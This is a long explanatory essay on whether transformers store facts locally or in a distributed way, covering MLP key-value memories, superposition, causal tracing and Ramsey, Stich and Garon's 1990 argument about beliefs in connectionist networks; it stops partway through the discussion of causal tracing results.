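# Is factual recall in transformers distributed or localized? The evidence and what it means for Ramsey's doubts about stored facts

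## How a transformer recalls a fact, and what "localized" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design from 2017. After training on large amounts of text, they can complete sentences that state facts. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a model will rank "German" first. The prompt doesn't contain that answer, so it must come from the network's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. Researchers call this factual recall, and they disagree about how the weights do it. Each fact might have a part of the network more or less to itself, which one could find and change, or all the facts might be mixed together across shared parts. Even before transformers existed, philosophers doubted that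 a network with distributed storage contains separate memories.

The Merkel prompt comes from *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026). In most experiments, researchers write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Angela Merkel, mother tongue, German), and count stored facts by counting triples.

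### From prompt to answer

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. (Suppose, for simplicity, that "Angela" and "Merkel" are one token each.) Every token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that may run to hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models that Hochman and colleagues studied. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part, and each part adds something to the vector at every position:

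new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream, which does no processing of its own, and adds its output to it. That output stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. It consists of many heads working in parallel. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, then adds in a transformed copy of the information at each, scaled by its weight. Information can only move forwards, so word order matters. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the vector at "Merkel" can already include information from "mother tongue". In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", those words come later, so anything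 the network looks up at "Merkel" can't depend on the question. Hochman and colleagues compared the two orders and saw no strong difference, though they had few prompts of the second kind.

After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final token, "is", to score every token in its vocabulary, and "German" gets the highest score.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers say "feed-forward layer") works on one position at a time. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

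W_out · f(W_in · x)

where x is the vector at that position, W_in and W_out are matrices of weights, and f is a simple function that, in the plainest version, turns negative numbers into zero. The numbers that come out of f are the activations of the layer's neurons, and there are typically four neurons for every dimension of the residual stream. Row i of W_in is the input vector of neuron i; call it k_i. Column i of W_out is its output vector, v_i. Multiplied out, the formula becomes

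f(k₁·x) v₁ + f(k₂·x) v₂ + f(k₃·x) v₃ + …

Each neuron compares x with its own k and adds its own v in proportion to the match. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the layer as a memory, with the k's as keys and the v's as values.

We can easily build a neuron by hand that stores the Merkel fact. Suppose one direction in the residual stream has strength 1 when the previous token was "Angela", and another has strength 1 when the present token is "Merkel". Let the key add the two, and let a constant term subtract 1.5. "Angela Davis" gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which f turns into zero. "Angela Merkel" gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the neuron activates and adds its value vector, which we can point towards "speaks German". *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) works through a similar idealized case with Michael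 Jordan and basketball, in which the association can consist of a single weight.

The key-value formula is algebra and holds for every such layer, but the claim that a given neuron in a trained network is the memory *of* something in particular is empirical, and its support is much patchier. Geva and colleagues picked 160 neurons at random from a 16-layer model and had graduate students look at the 25 training passages that activated each one most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. A first-layer neuron responded to text ending in "substitutes", and a top-layer neuron to text about television shows. These patterns are phrasings and topics, not facts about one person. The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, a value vector's highest-scoring word matched the actual next word of its neuron's top passage only about 3.5%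 of the time, though this was far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's highest-scoring word was not the highest-scoring word of any single neuron in it.

In newer models such as Llama 3.1, a neuron's activation is the product of two comparisons with x, instead of the one used in older designs. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) write out this version of the formula in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. The output is still a weighted sum of value vectors, so the key-value reading still applies, with a pair of vectors for each key.

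### Superposition

Facts are harder to find in a network if some neurons stand for more than one thing, and superposition is one reason to expect that they do. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks. It treats a feature (a property of the input, such as "this person speaks German") as a direction in the space of activations, and shows that a network can represent more features than the space has dimensions.

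Suppose a vector has two numbers, and three features, A, B and C, have directions 120 degrees apart in the plane. We read how active a feature is by taking the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero.

| Active features | Vector | Raw readings of A, B, C | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
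| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

One feature at a time comes through perfectly, two together come through at half strength, and three cancel out. The scheme is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Facts seem to meet this condition, since hardly any sentence needs both Merkel's mother tongue and Michael Jordan's sport. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 90% sparsity it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Large spaces have far more room than a plane. The number of exactly perpendicular directions equals the number of dimensions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with it. Elhage and colleagues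 called it "very unclear" how much of this carries over from toy networks to language models.

Superposition does not by itself rule out the key-value picture. As Beckmann observes, a weight matrix can still turn the "Angela Merkel" direction into a vector that points strongly towards "German", so the association holds between directions rather than neurons. This is correct for a single matrix, but an MLP layer has two, and between them f acts on each neuron separately. If a direction is spread across hundreds of neurons, f transforms each of its hundreds of components separately, and following the whole lookup may require understanding all of them.

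### The three-stage account of recall

Researchers usually describe the route from "Merkel" to "German" in three stages. Early attention heads combine the subject's tokens, so the vector at "Merkel" also reflects "Angela". MLP layers then add attributes of the person to that vector, such as politician, chancellor, Germany and German. Finally, attention heads in later layers carry the relevant attribute to the end of the prompt, where the vector at "is" already encodes the relation.

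Much of the evidence comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which tested two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 prompts each. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject over a band of middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and did so at earlier layers, which suggests that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

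To test enrichment, they found the 50 vocabulary words closest to the vector at the last subject token and counted how many also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers cut the share by about 88%, whereas doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

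The last stage is the least clear-cut. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention layer added a vector to the final position whose top word was the model's answer. In the remaining 31.8%, no attention layer visibly did this, though the method for translating internal vectors into words is only approximate. At least one MLP layer added such a vector in 31.3% of prompts. Attention also does not simply copy the answer across, because before the transfer the answer ranked on average about 1,000th among the words that the subject's vector favoured. Where attention did deliver the answer, some head's own weights linked the subject to it in 30% of GPT-2 cases and 39% of GPT-J cases. So it is too simple to say that MLP layers store facts and attention only transports them.

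The three-stage account also doesn't cover every fact. The right completion of "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" depends on the year. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, put the year at the front of such prompts and found that four recent models use it through two routes. In the first, the year changes the vector at the subject's last token so that it favours that year's club. In the second, the final position attends to the year directly, and upper MLP layers turn it into a preference for the right club. The contributions of the two routes add together, and the models use both for most prompts. The three-stage account is still the standard starting point, but describing recall as looking up a triple fits only the easy cases.

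### Three questions about place

"Where is the fact?" can mean at least three things, and papers often slide from one to another.

Asking where a fact is in a transformer can mean asking which weights store it. These weights are the same whether or not anyone has mentioned Merkel. It can also mean asking where the activations carry the fact during a particular run. Beckmann suggests that this contrast between weights and activations matches the one philosophers draw between dispositional beliefs, which a person has even while asleep, and occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment. Finally, it can mean asking where an intervention changes the model's answer. Most experiments measure this, and the location they find need not match either of the other two.

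*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) shows how much they can differ. It uses activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run into the same place in another run to see whether the output changes. The two runs might be prompts about the capitals of France and Japan. In the early layers of four models, patching the vector at the country's token switched the answer (in this example, from Paris to Tokyo) in 90–100% of cases, while patching the vector at the final token did so in about 2.4%. In late layers the pattern reversed, and the answer switched in 88–97% of cases when the final token was patched and 2–4% when the country's token was. The reversal came around layers 20 to 22 of 32 in Llama-3-8B.

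Agarwal concludes that information about the country is available early and starts to determine the answer late. "Available" is a weak claim at the very bottom of the network, where the patch does little more than replace the word "France" with "Japan". Its success there shows that later layers still depend on that position. It does not show that anything like "Tokyo" has appeared there yet, let alone which weights connect Japan with Tokyo.

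Changing weights is another kind of intervention. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the layers where a patching method located facts with the layers where changing the weights most reliably rewrote them, and found the two "essentially unrelated". The three questions therefore don't all have the same answer.

### What counts as a place, and what counts as distributed

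A claim of localization also needs to specify a unit. The coarsest unit in common use is the layer, but naming a layer is still imprecise. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues examined in 2020, the MLP part of each layer holds over eight million weights.

A neuron is a far smaller unit. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes "entity cells", single neurons that respond to one person or thing across many prompts. It is hard to say how much meaning neurons carry in general. Ye and colleagues found them nearly as interpretable as directions extracted by a separate network trained for the purpose. But one of their measures, how well a few units predict properties of a text, barely distinguishes neurons in Gemma-2-2B, which scored 0.83, from a network with *random* weights, which scored 0.80.

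A direction can involve many neurons. The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The feature became active for mentions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When researchers fixed its activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model's output described the model as the bridge itself. But such a direction is a pattern of activations, so finding one identifies information present during a run without showing which weights produced it.

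The newest candidate for a unit of the weights themselves is the weight component, one of a set of very simple matrices that add up to a whole weight matrix. Each component responds to one direction and writes another. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) adds to each component a function that marks the tokens at which the component matters. A component that took in "Angela Merkel" and put out "German" would be about as local as a stored fact could get, even if it involved every neuron in its layer, so whether a fact counts as localized depends on the kind of unit considered.

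"Distributed" is similarly ambiguous. A fact is *spread* if it takes many parts to deliver it. A part is *shared* if it serves many facts. Storage is *redundant* if several sets of parts can each deliver the same fact. Any of these can occur without the others. In the propeller example, B is spread over both numbers, and both numbers are shared among features, but nothing is redundant.

Removing a part has a different effect in each case. If the fact is spread across several parts, recall of it gets worse. If the part is shared, recall of other facts gets worse too. If the storage is redundant, the answer may not change, so the result would look the same as if the part had nothing to do with the fact.

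Hochman and colleagues report all three at the level of layers. Most of the facts they tested needed several layers, the same layer could help recall many facts, and for most facts they could force the model to use a second, deeper set of layers. They say it is unclear whether the model uses these deeper layers to recall facts in an ordinary run. Because they studied whole layers, a fact that needs six layers might still occupy only one narrow component in each, which someone could remove without affecting anything else the model has stored.

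## Ramsey's argument that a distributed network stores no separate facts

Long before there were language models to test, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) claimed in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that in neural networks of a certain kind, no state corresponds to any single belief or memory. They concluded that if human memory works like one of these networks, beliefs do not exist.

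The networks belonged to connectionism, a movement in cognitive science that explained thinking by the activity of many simple connected units instead of rules for handling symbols. Eliminativism about a thing is the view that it does not exist. People stopped believing in witches once they had better explanations for the calamities they had blamed on them, and physicists dropped caloric, the fluid that an earlier theory used to explain heat, for a similar reason. But a theory can also be wrong about things that do exist, as Ptolemy's was about how the planets move. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule separates the two kinds of case. Whether anything in the new theory is close enough to the old theory's objects to count as the same thing is a judgement call.

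Ramsey and colleagues also claimed only that if networks of this kind give the right account of human memory, there are no beliefs. They thought it was too early to tell whether such networks do give the right account. A reader who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can instead conclude that human memory is not such a network. For this reason, they expected Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, sharp critics of connectionism, to welcome the argument.

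### What common sense assumes about a belief

The old theory in this case is folk psychology, which is the everyday way of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. Ramsey and colleagues say that folk psychology treats beliefs as functionally discrete, semantically interpretable states that cause other beliefs and, in the end, behaviour. They call this cluster of claims propositional modularity. "Semantically interpretable" means that each state has a content, such as that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They explain "functionally discrete" mostly by example.

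By common sense, Henry could wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator and nothing else. He could not have held that belief without knowing what cars, keys and refrigerators are. The claim is only that, given this background, one belief can come or go while the rest stay. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, thinks even this needs qualifying, because somebody who forgets having unplugged the phone also forgets having unplugged something, which we ordinarily count as a further belief. A fair version of the demand must therefore allow someone who loses a belief to lose its immediate consequences too.

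The second example is about which belief a person uses in an inference. Inspector Clouseau has heard the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief is enough to infer that the butler is lying. Common sense assumes there is a fact about whether Clouseau drew the inference from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. He may have long known that the hotel was closed but not used that belief this time. In a parallel story, Alice has two reasons to go to her office, sending e-mail and seeing her research assistant, and may act on only one of them.

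Common sense also groups people by what they believe. People who believe that snow in the mountains will delay the train typically expect a late train once they learn that there is snow. The predicate "believes that snow delays the train" can therefore appear in law-like generalizations about these people, whatever else they do or don't have in common. Philosophers call such a predicate projectable.

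An older type of memory model, the semantic network, fits this picture in every respect. Each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. A modeller can delete one node without changing the others. A search may finish without activating the node for "cats have paws". Psychologists who test such models treat everyone who remembers that the policeman arrested the hippie as belonging to one psychological kind.

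### Networks A and B

Not every neural network conflicts with folk psychology. If one unit stood for dogs and another for fur, a strong connection between them could simply *be* the belief that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues restrict their argument to networks with three features:

- The weights and biases (constant terms) encode information in a widely distributed way, so that nobody can isolate the part that represents a given proposition.
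- The hidden units, which lie between input and output, do not individually stand for anything recognizable.
- Researchers offer the network as a theory of memory itself, in competition with theories such as the semantic network.

The last condition is needed because a network model could describe how the brain implements a semantic network, much as circuits implement a program. Both descriptions could then be true, and the network model would give no reason to deny that beliefs exist.

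To have a concrete case, they built Network A, which judges whether simple sentences are true. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Half of the input units encode the subject of the sentence and half encode the property. Some of the codes were:

| Sentence | Subject units | Property units | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
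| Fish have fins | 11110000 | 00001100 | true |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | false |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | true |

They trained Network A on ten true sentences and six false ones using backpropagation, which adjusts a network's weights and biases to reduce its errors. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set.

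Everything Network A has learned is in its 68 weights and five biases. Many of these numbers contribute to its judgement of "Dogs have fur", and each also contributes to its judgements of many other sentences. Unlike a semantic network, Network A seems to have no separate part for each proposition. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in one of the network's judgements.

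Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B, which has the same design as Network A, on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the new sentence would appear as one new node, and one could ask whether a later search had used it. But Networks A and B differ in many places, and Ramsey and colleagues see no way to match any of the differences to the new sentence. They also use the comparison to argue that networks that have learned the same fact have no projectable feature in common that connectionist theory could describe. Both networks have learned that dogs have fur, and a network trained on a few more or fewer sentences would learn it too, with different weights. To a connectionist, these networks are a "chaotically disjunctive set", whereas common sense treats those who believe that dogs have fur as a kind. Ramsey and colleagues credit Fodor with suggesting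 this form of the argument.

Their own input codes would let someone erase "Fish have eggs", the one proposition they added to make their point, without changing any of Network B's other answers. They don't discuss this difficulty. The first two property units are on in "Fish have eggs" and off in all 16 of the original sentences. A weight only has an effect when its input unit is on, so the eight weights leading from these two units don't affect the other 16 answers. Someone could therefore reset those weights so that "Fish have eggs" produces the same hidden activations as "Fish have legs", which the network rejects. Network B would then reject "Fish have eggs" too.

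This is an accident of the encoding. Nothing similar is true of "Dogs have fur", because every input unit active for that sentence is also active for others. Still, Ramsey and his coauthors inferred from inspecting Network B's weights that it has no separable parts, and they report no attempt to remove a single sentence.

### Three tests for a stored fact

The points on which the semantic network and Network A supposedly differ can serve as tests for any other network, including a transformer.

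A system passes the separability test, which comes from the Henry example, if it can gain or lose one fact while keeping the others, allowing for Egan's point about immediate consequences. A transformer would pass for Merkel's mother tongue if some change to its weights removed only that fact, so that it could still correctly name the office she held and the languages other politicians speak.

The causal-role test comes from the Clouseau and Alice examples. A system passes if there is a definite answer to which stored facts it used on a given occasion. A model might produce "German" from a stored fact about Merkel's mother tongue, or from her birthplace, Hamburg, together with the language that most people born there speak. To pass, the model must have actually used one of these routes, or both. This test is harder to pass than the first, because a successful deletion shows that the model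 can lose a fact, but not which facts it used on a particular occasion.

The common-kind test comes from the comparison of A and B. Different systems that store the same fact pass the test if they share some feature that a theory of such systems can describe. Giving the right answer doesn't count as such a feature, because if it did, any two networks with the same behaviour would pass.

None of the three conditions depends on where a fact is stored. A fact could be spread over every layer and still meet all three, and Ramsey and colleagues come close to saying so when they answer their critics.

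### Hidden codes, activation patterns and dispositions

Some critics dismissed Networks A and B as toys. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, among others, doubted that such networks could scale up to thousands of propositions. Others pointed out that Henry can learn where the keys are by being told once, with nothing like the retraining that took Network A to Network B. Ramsey and colleagues had some answers, such as the correct judgement about cats' legs, but said that they did not need any. If networks of this type turn out to be bad models of human memory, the "if" of their thesis is false, and a conditional with a false "if" is true. (Language models have since settled the question of scale, at least for what a network can learn.)

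A more serious objection is that the networks may store propositions discretely, but in a way that is hard to see. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across distant memory addresses, linked in complicated ways. Someone with a full list of what each address contains would struggle to say where the sentence is. But the sentence is still functionally discrete, because a person who knew the system well enough could erase it and leave every other sentence untouched.

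Ramsey and colleagues don't dispute the example. They concede that Network A might contain a hidden code of this sort, that they have no argument that comes close to ruling one out, and that finding one would seriously undermine their case. They answer only that the burden of proof is on the critic, because the mere possibility of such a code doesn't threaten their argument. That was a reasonable reply in 1990, but it also makes their argument depend on an empirical premise that could be tested with a good enough method. Causal tracing later seemed to many to be that method and to have found the hidden code.

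Another proposal was to identify each belief with the distinct activation pattern its sentence produces. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", for example, its four hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12). Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they probably hadn't thought of it today. A network has only one activation pattern at a time, and it has the pattern for a sentence only while that sentence is its input. This seems right, and it carries over to transformers. A vector at "Merkel" that encodes "German" during a single run may be the fact in use, but it can't be what the model retains between runs.

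A natural reply is that the belief is the network's *disposition* to produce the pattern. Just as a sugar cube is soluble even when there is no water around, Network A is disposed to go to (21, 75, 73, 12) even when nobody is asking about dogs. Some critics added that philosophers already distinguish dispositional from occurrent beliefs, a distinction Beckmann has since applied to a transformer's weights and activations. Ramsey and colleagues agree that dispositions last long enough, but they object that these dispositions are not discrete. Suppose a network is disposed to respond in certain ways to sentences about the hotel, the train and the butler. When it responds to the sentence about the butler, they see no way to make sense of the claim that its disposition about the hotel played a part and its disposition about the train did not, because the same weights produce all three responses.

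The whole argument depends on this step, which they support with a challenge more than a proof. They infer that because the same weights underlie two dispositions, nothing could make one active and the other idle. Most of the replies were about this inference.

### Whether shared weights rule out separate facts

Egan sets out Ramsey and colleagues' argument in four steps. The network has no discrete parts that represent individual propositions. Therefore, no representation of a particular proposition plays a causal role in what the network computes. Folk psychology says that particular beliefs do play causal roles. Therefore, if the mind is such a network, folk psychology is false. Egan accepts the first step for many networks but denies that the second follows from it. It would follow only if a representation had to be a discrete part to have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues give no argument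 for that. Researchers who work with distributed representations think these representations do have effects.

This is a good objection to the argument as Egan states it, but it does not fully answer the Clouseau example. Ramsey and colleagues can agree that the information in Network A has effects and still deny that one piece of it has effects on an occasion when another has none. The example requires this selective activity, so a critic has to show that weights can be shared and still act selectively.

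A small example shows that they can. A layer has two inputs, two outputs and four weights, and it multiplies the inputs by the weights and adds the results. It should map (1, 1) to (4, 2) and (1, −1) to (2, 6). We can work out the weights each association needs by itself, then add the two sets together.

| | For the first association | For the second association | Sum: the layer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
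| Into output 1 | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 3, 1 |
| Into output 2 | 1, 1 | 3, −3 | 4, −2 |

The layer now gives both answers correctly. Each association uses all four weights, and each weight serves both associations, so the storage is fully distributed. Yet on the input (1, 1), the second association contributes 1 − 1 = 0 to one output and 3 − 3 = 0 to the other, so only the first association affects the result. Subtracting the first association's four numbers from the weights removes it and leaves the answer to (1, −1) at exactly (2, 6). The layer therefore passes both the separability test and the causal-role test, even though neither association has its own weights.

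The example works neatly because its two inputs are perpendicular. The inputs in Network A are not. All its sentences about dogs share four active subject units, so removing "Dogs have fur" in this way would also affect "Dogs have paws". The hidden units also transform what they receive before passing it on, so the contributions no longer simply add up. A defender of the 1990 argument could also object that the same four weights can be split in countless other ways, and that this split looks natural only because we are interested in two particular inputs. Still, the general inference from shared weights to inseparable facts is invalid. Whether the facts in a given network are separable depends on how much its inputs overlap and on what happens between its layers, so it has to be checked case by case.

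Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, used their own network to challenge the same inference. They took Ramsey and colleagues to assume that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every representation they encode is active, and they offered their network as a clear counterexample. Egan cites it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. Ramsey replied that no feature of their model is both truly distributed and causally discrete. He partly conceded on the common-kind test, saying that he was more inclined to agree with Forster and Saidel and would now put the point differently. That test therefore has less support than the other two, even from Ramsey, who helped propose it.

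Egan has a second defence, which applies if connectionist theory finds no role for individual representations. Geneticists say that a certain gene causes sickle-cell anaemia. As Egan describes it, the complex chemical structure that makes up the gene probably has no special significance in biochemistry, and the laws of biochemistry need not mention it. Yet nobody concludes that the gene does nothing. Similarly, a belief could be discrete in psychological terms even if it looks like an arbitrary tangle in a theory of weights and units. This bears most directly on the common-kind test, which requires a common feature in the vocabulary of the lower-level theory. If Egan is right, the test should not insist on that vocabulary.

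This rests on a more modest view of folk psychology, Egan's "minimalist" reading, which treats beliefs as internal states with contents and effects but leaves open how brains or networks realize them. Six-year-olds are quite competent at explaining people's behaviour in terms of beliefs, and there is no evidence that they assume anything about discrete structures in the head. Only something bizarre could refute a theory this modest. Egan's example is a robot that looks and acts like a person but is steered by Martians using remote control, so its behaviour isn't caused by beliefs of its own. Bogdan also denies that commonsense psychology is committed to a definite architecture of the mind, and he does so without presupposing any specific analysis of what commonsense psychology is.

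Minimalism protects beliefs from most discoveries about wiring, but it doesn't remove the Clouseau problem, because Egan accepts that folk psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity. If there is a fact about whether Clouseau reasoned from the hotel or from the train, something inside him has to differ between the two cases, even if the difference is spread across half the network. A network in which nothing differed would still be a problem for Egan. Her reply removes the demand for a discrete part, but the first two tests still apply because they don't require one.

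### Whether weights represent anything at all

In 1990 Ramsey and colleagues accepted that Network A as a whole stores information about its 16 sentences, and denied only that it stores them separately. Ramsey's 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered* goes further. Its chapter on networks' stored knowledge, "Tacit representation and its problems", argues that cognitive scientists should give up the idea that a system can represent something "tacitly", through its dispositions. On this view, the weights of a trained network don't represent its facts, either one by one or all together.

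The argument starts from what Ramsey calls the job description challenge, which requires anyone who calls an internal state a representation to explain how it functions as one. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, quotes Ramsey's comparison with a biologist who claims to have found a pump in some organism. Asked how it works as a pump, the biologist says only that it absorbs a chemical, which sounds more like a sponge. According to Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, a representation must have content and interact causally with other states, and its content must help to explain what it does. If the content is "just along for the ride", there is no reason to call the state a representation. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, reworks the challenge for states that shape what a system does, such as motor commands.

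Ramsey argues that tacit representations fail the challenge. A network is said to know something tacitly because its weights dispose it to give the right outputs, but all physical things have dispositions. As Tonneau reports the argument, this standard would mean that a photocopier knows how to collate papers and a vase represents the fact that it will break if someone hits it hard enough. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of the book, Ramsey complains that many theorists now describe whatever machinery produces a system's performance as an encoding of its knowledge. It would then be impossible to state a purely mechanical account of the mind, since any mechanism that worked would count as representing something. Ramsey thinks it would be more accurate to speak of dispositions than representations.

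Ramsey's conclusion about the mind is still conditional, as it was in 1990. The blog review *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation* presented him as endorsing both connectionism and the elimination of folk psychology. He replied in the comments that he endorses no particular architecture, and that some readers may prefer to reject that sort of connectionism because eliminativism "seems so crazy".

The vase is a fair warning against calling every disposition knowledge, but it is less clear that a trained network is like a vase. Ramsey fully accepts one kind of internal representation, a model that shares the structure of its subject and that the system uses to draw conclusions, as people use a map. He thinks this kind belongs to classical theories, which explain thinking by operations on symbols. Sprevak replies that connectionists explain success in the same way, by supposing that the network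 contains a usable model of its surroundings. In *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?*, Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez (2009) give an example close to factual recall. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on family relationships, and it inferred relationships that were not in its training data. They argue that the relations between the network's hidden activation patterns had come to mirror the relations between the relatives, so the network had a model of the family in Ramsey's sense. If so, the network represents its subject matter, which answers Ramsey's 2007 book. It does not answer the 1990 argument, because a map can represent a whole town without having a removable part for each fact about it.

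In *Representations gone mental*, Morgan (2013) objects to the argument about dispositions in a footnote that he describes as only a rough sketch. He thinks the argument relies on a misleading picture of an explicit representation as a word printed on a page. A symbol in an ordinary computer is the standard example of something explicit. Yet the computer may store it in pieces scattered arbitrarily through memory, and those pieces amount to that symbol only because of how the processor reads them, that is, because of the dispositions they give the system. If dispositions disqualify a network's weights, they also disqualify the computer's symbols, which is a conclusion Ramsey does not want to accept.

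Morgan's example is nearly the same as one that Ramsey and colleagues discussed in 1990, in which a sentence is scattered over a computer's memory. It shows that something can be a representation even if it is scattered and only the rest of the system can read it. However, a programmer can find and delete the pieces of one symbol without touching any other symbol, and Morgan gives no reason to think the same is true of a fact in a network's weights.

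## Early evidence for localized facts: causal tracing and targeted edits

In 2021, researchers claimed to have found facts in small sets of neurons and edited them there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked at whole layers instead. They used a method they called causal tracing, in which they changed activations during a run to see which ones mattered for the answer. They then changed the weights at the location they had identified, to see whether they could replace one fact with another. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers.

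### The three runs of causal tracing

Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt. One prompt used was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
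3. In the restored run, they add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they put back the vector saved from the clean run. The later layers then continue as usual. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that vector carried something the model could use to get the answer.

Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where restoration helps. Meng and colleagues set the noise at three times the normal spread of the input vectors, because with much weaker noise the first two runs were too similar to measure anything.

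They reported the effect of a restoration as a difference in probability, restored minus corrupted. Such differences are hard to compare between facts, since a model that was never confident of an answer has little probability to regain. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* therefore uses a fraction:

tracing effect = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A tracing effect of 0 means that restoring the vector left the probability unchanged, and 1 means that it returned the probability to its level in the clean run. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring a vector raised it to 0.5, the tracing effect would be (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.54, meaning that this one vector recovered a little over half of the probability lost to the noise.

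The fractions for different vectors don't have to add up to 1. The residual stream carries everything that earlier layers have added, so restoring the vector at layer 15 also restores what layers 1 to 14 added at that token. A large effect at layer 15 shows that the information is present by then, but not that layer 15 added it.

### Middle layers at the end of the subject

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoration helped most at the final token of the prompt in the last layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first result is unsurprising, because the model's answer is computed from that position. At the subject's last token, restoring a single vector at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average,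 nearly half of what the noise had removed. The best layer varied by fact, and choosing it separately for each fact brought the average probability to 19.5%.

To find out which parts of the network supplied the information, they restored only the outputs of MLP layers, or only those of attention. Restoring one layer's output had "generally negligible effects", so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time, about a fifth of the network. At the last subject token, the best window of MLP outputs raised the probability by 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more.

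They also ran a more informative test that did not depend on restoring windows. They restored a vector at the last subject token but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers now had no effect, whereas restoring vectors in higher layers worked almost as well as before. Freezing attention did not produce this difference. We would expect this if the early vectors contain little more than the subject's name, and middle MLP layers use the name to look up something about the subject. This fits the three-stage account of recall, and Geva and colleagues later got a similar result by zeroing MLP outputs.

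Causal traces of other models, with 334 million to 20 billion weights, looked broadly similar, though the effect peaked at different layers. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers also had a visible effect at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues took this as a sign that attention weights may play a larger role in storing facts in those models.

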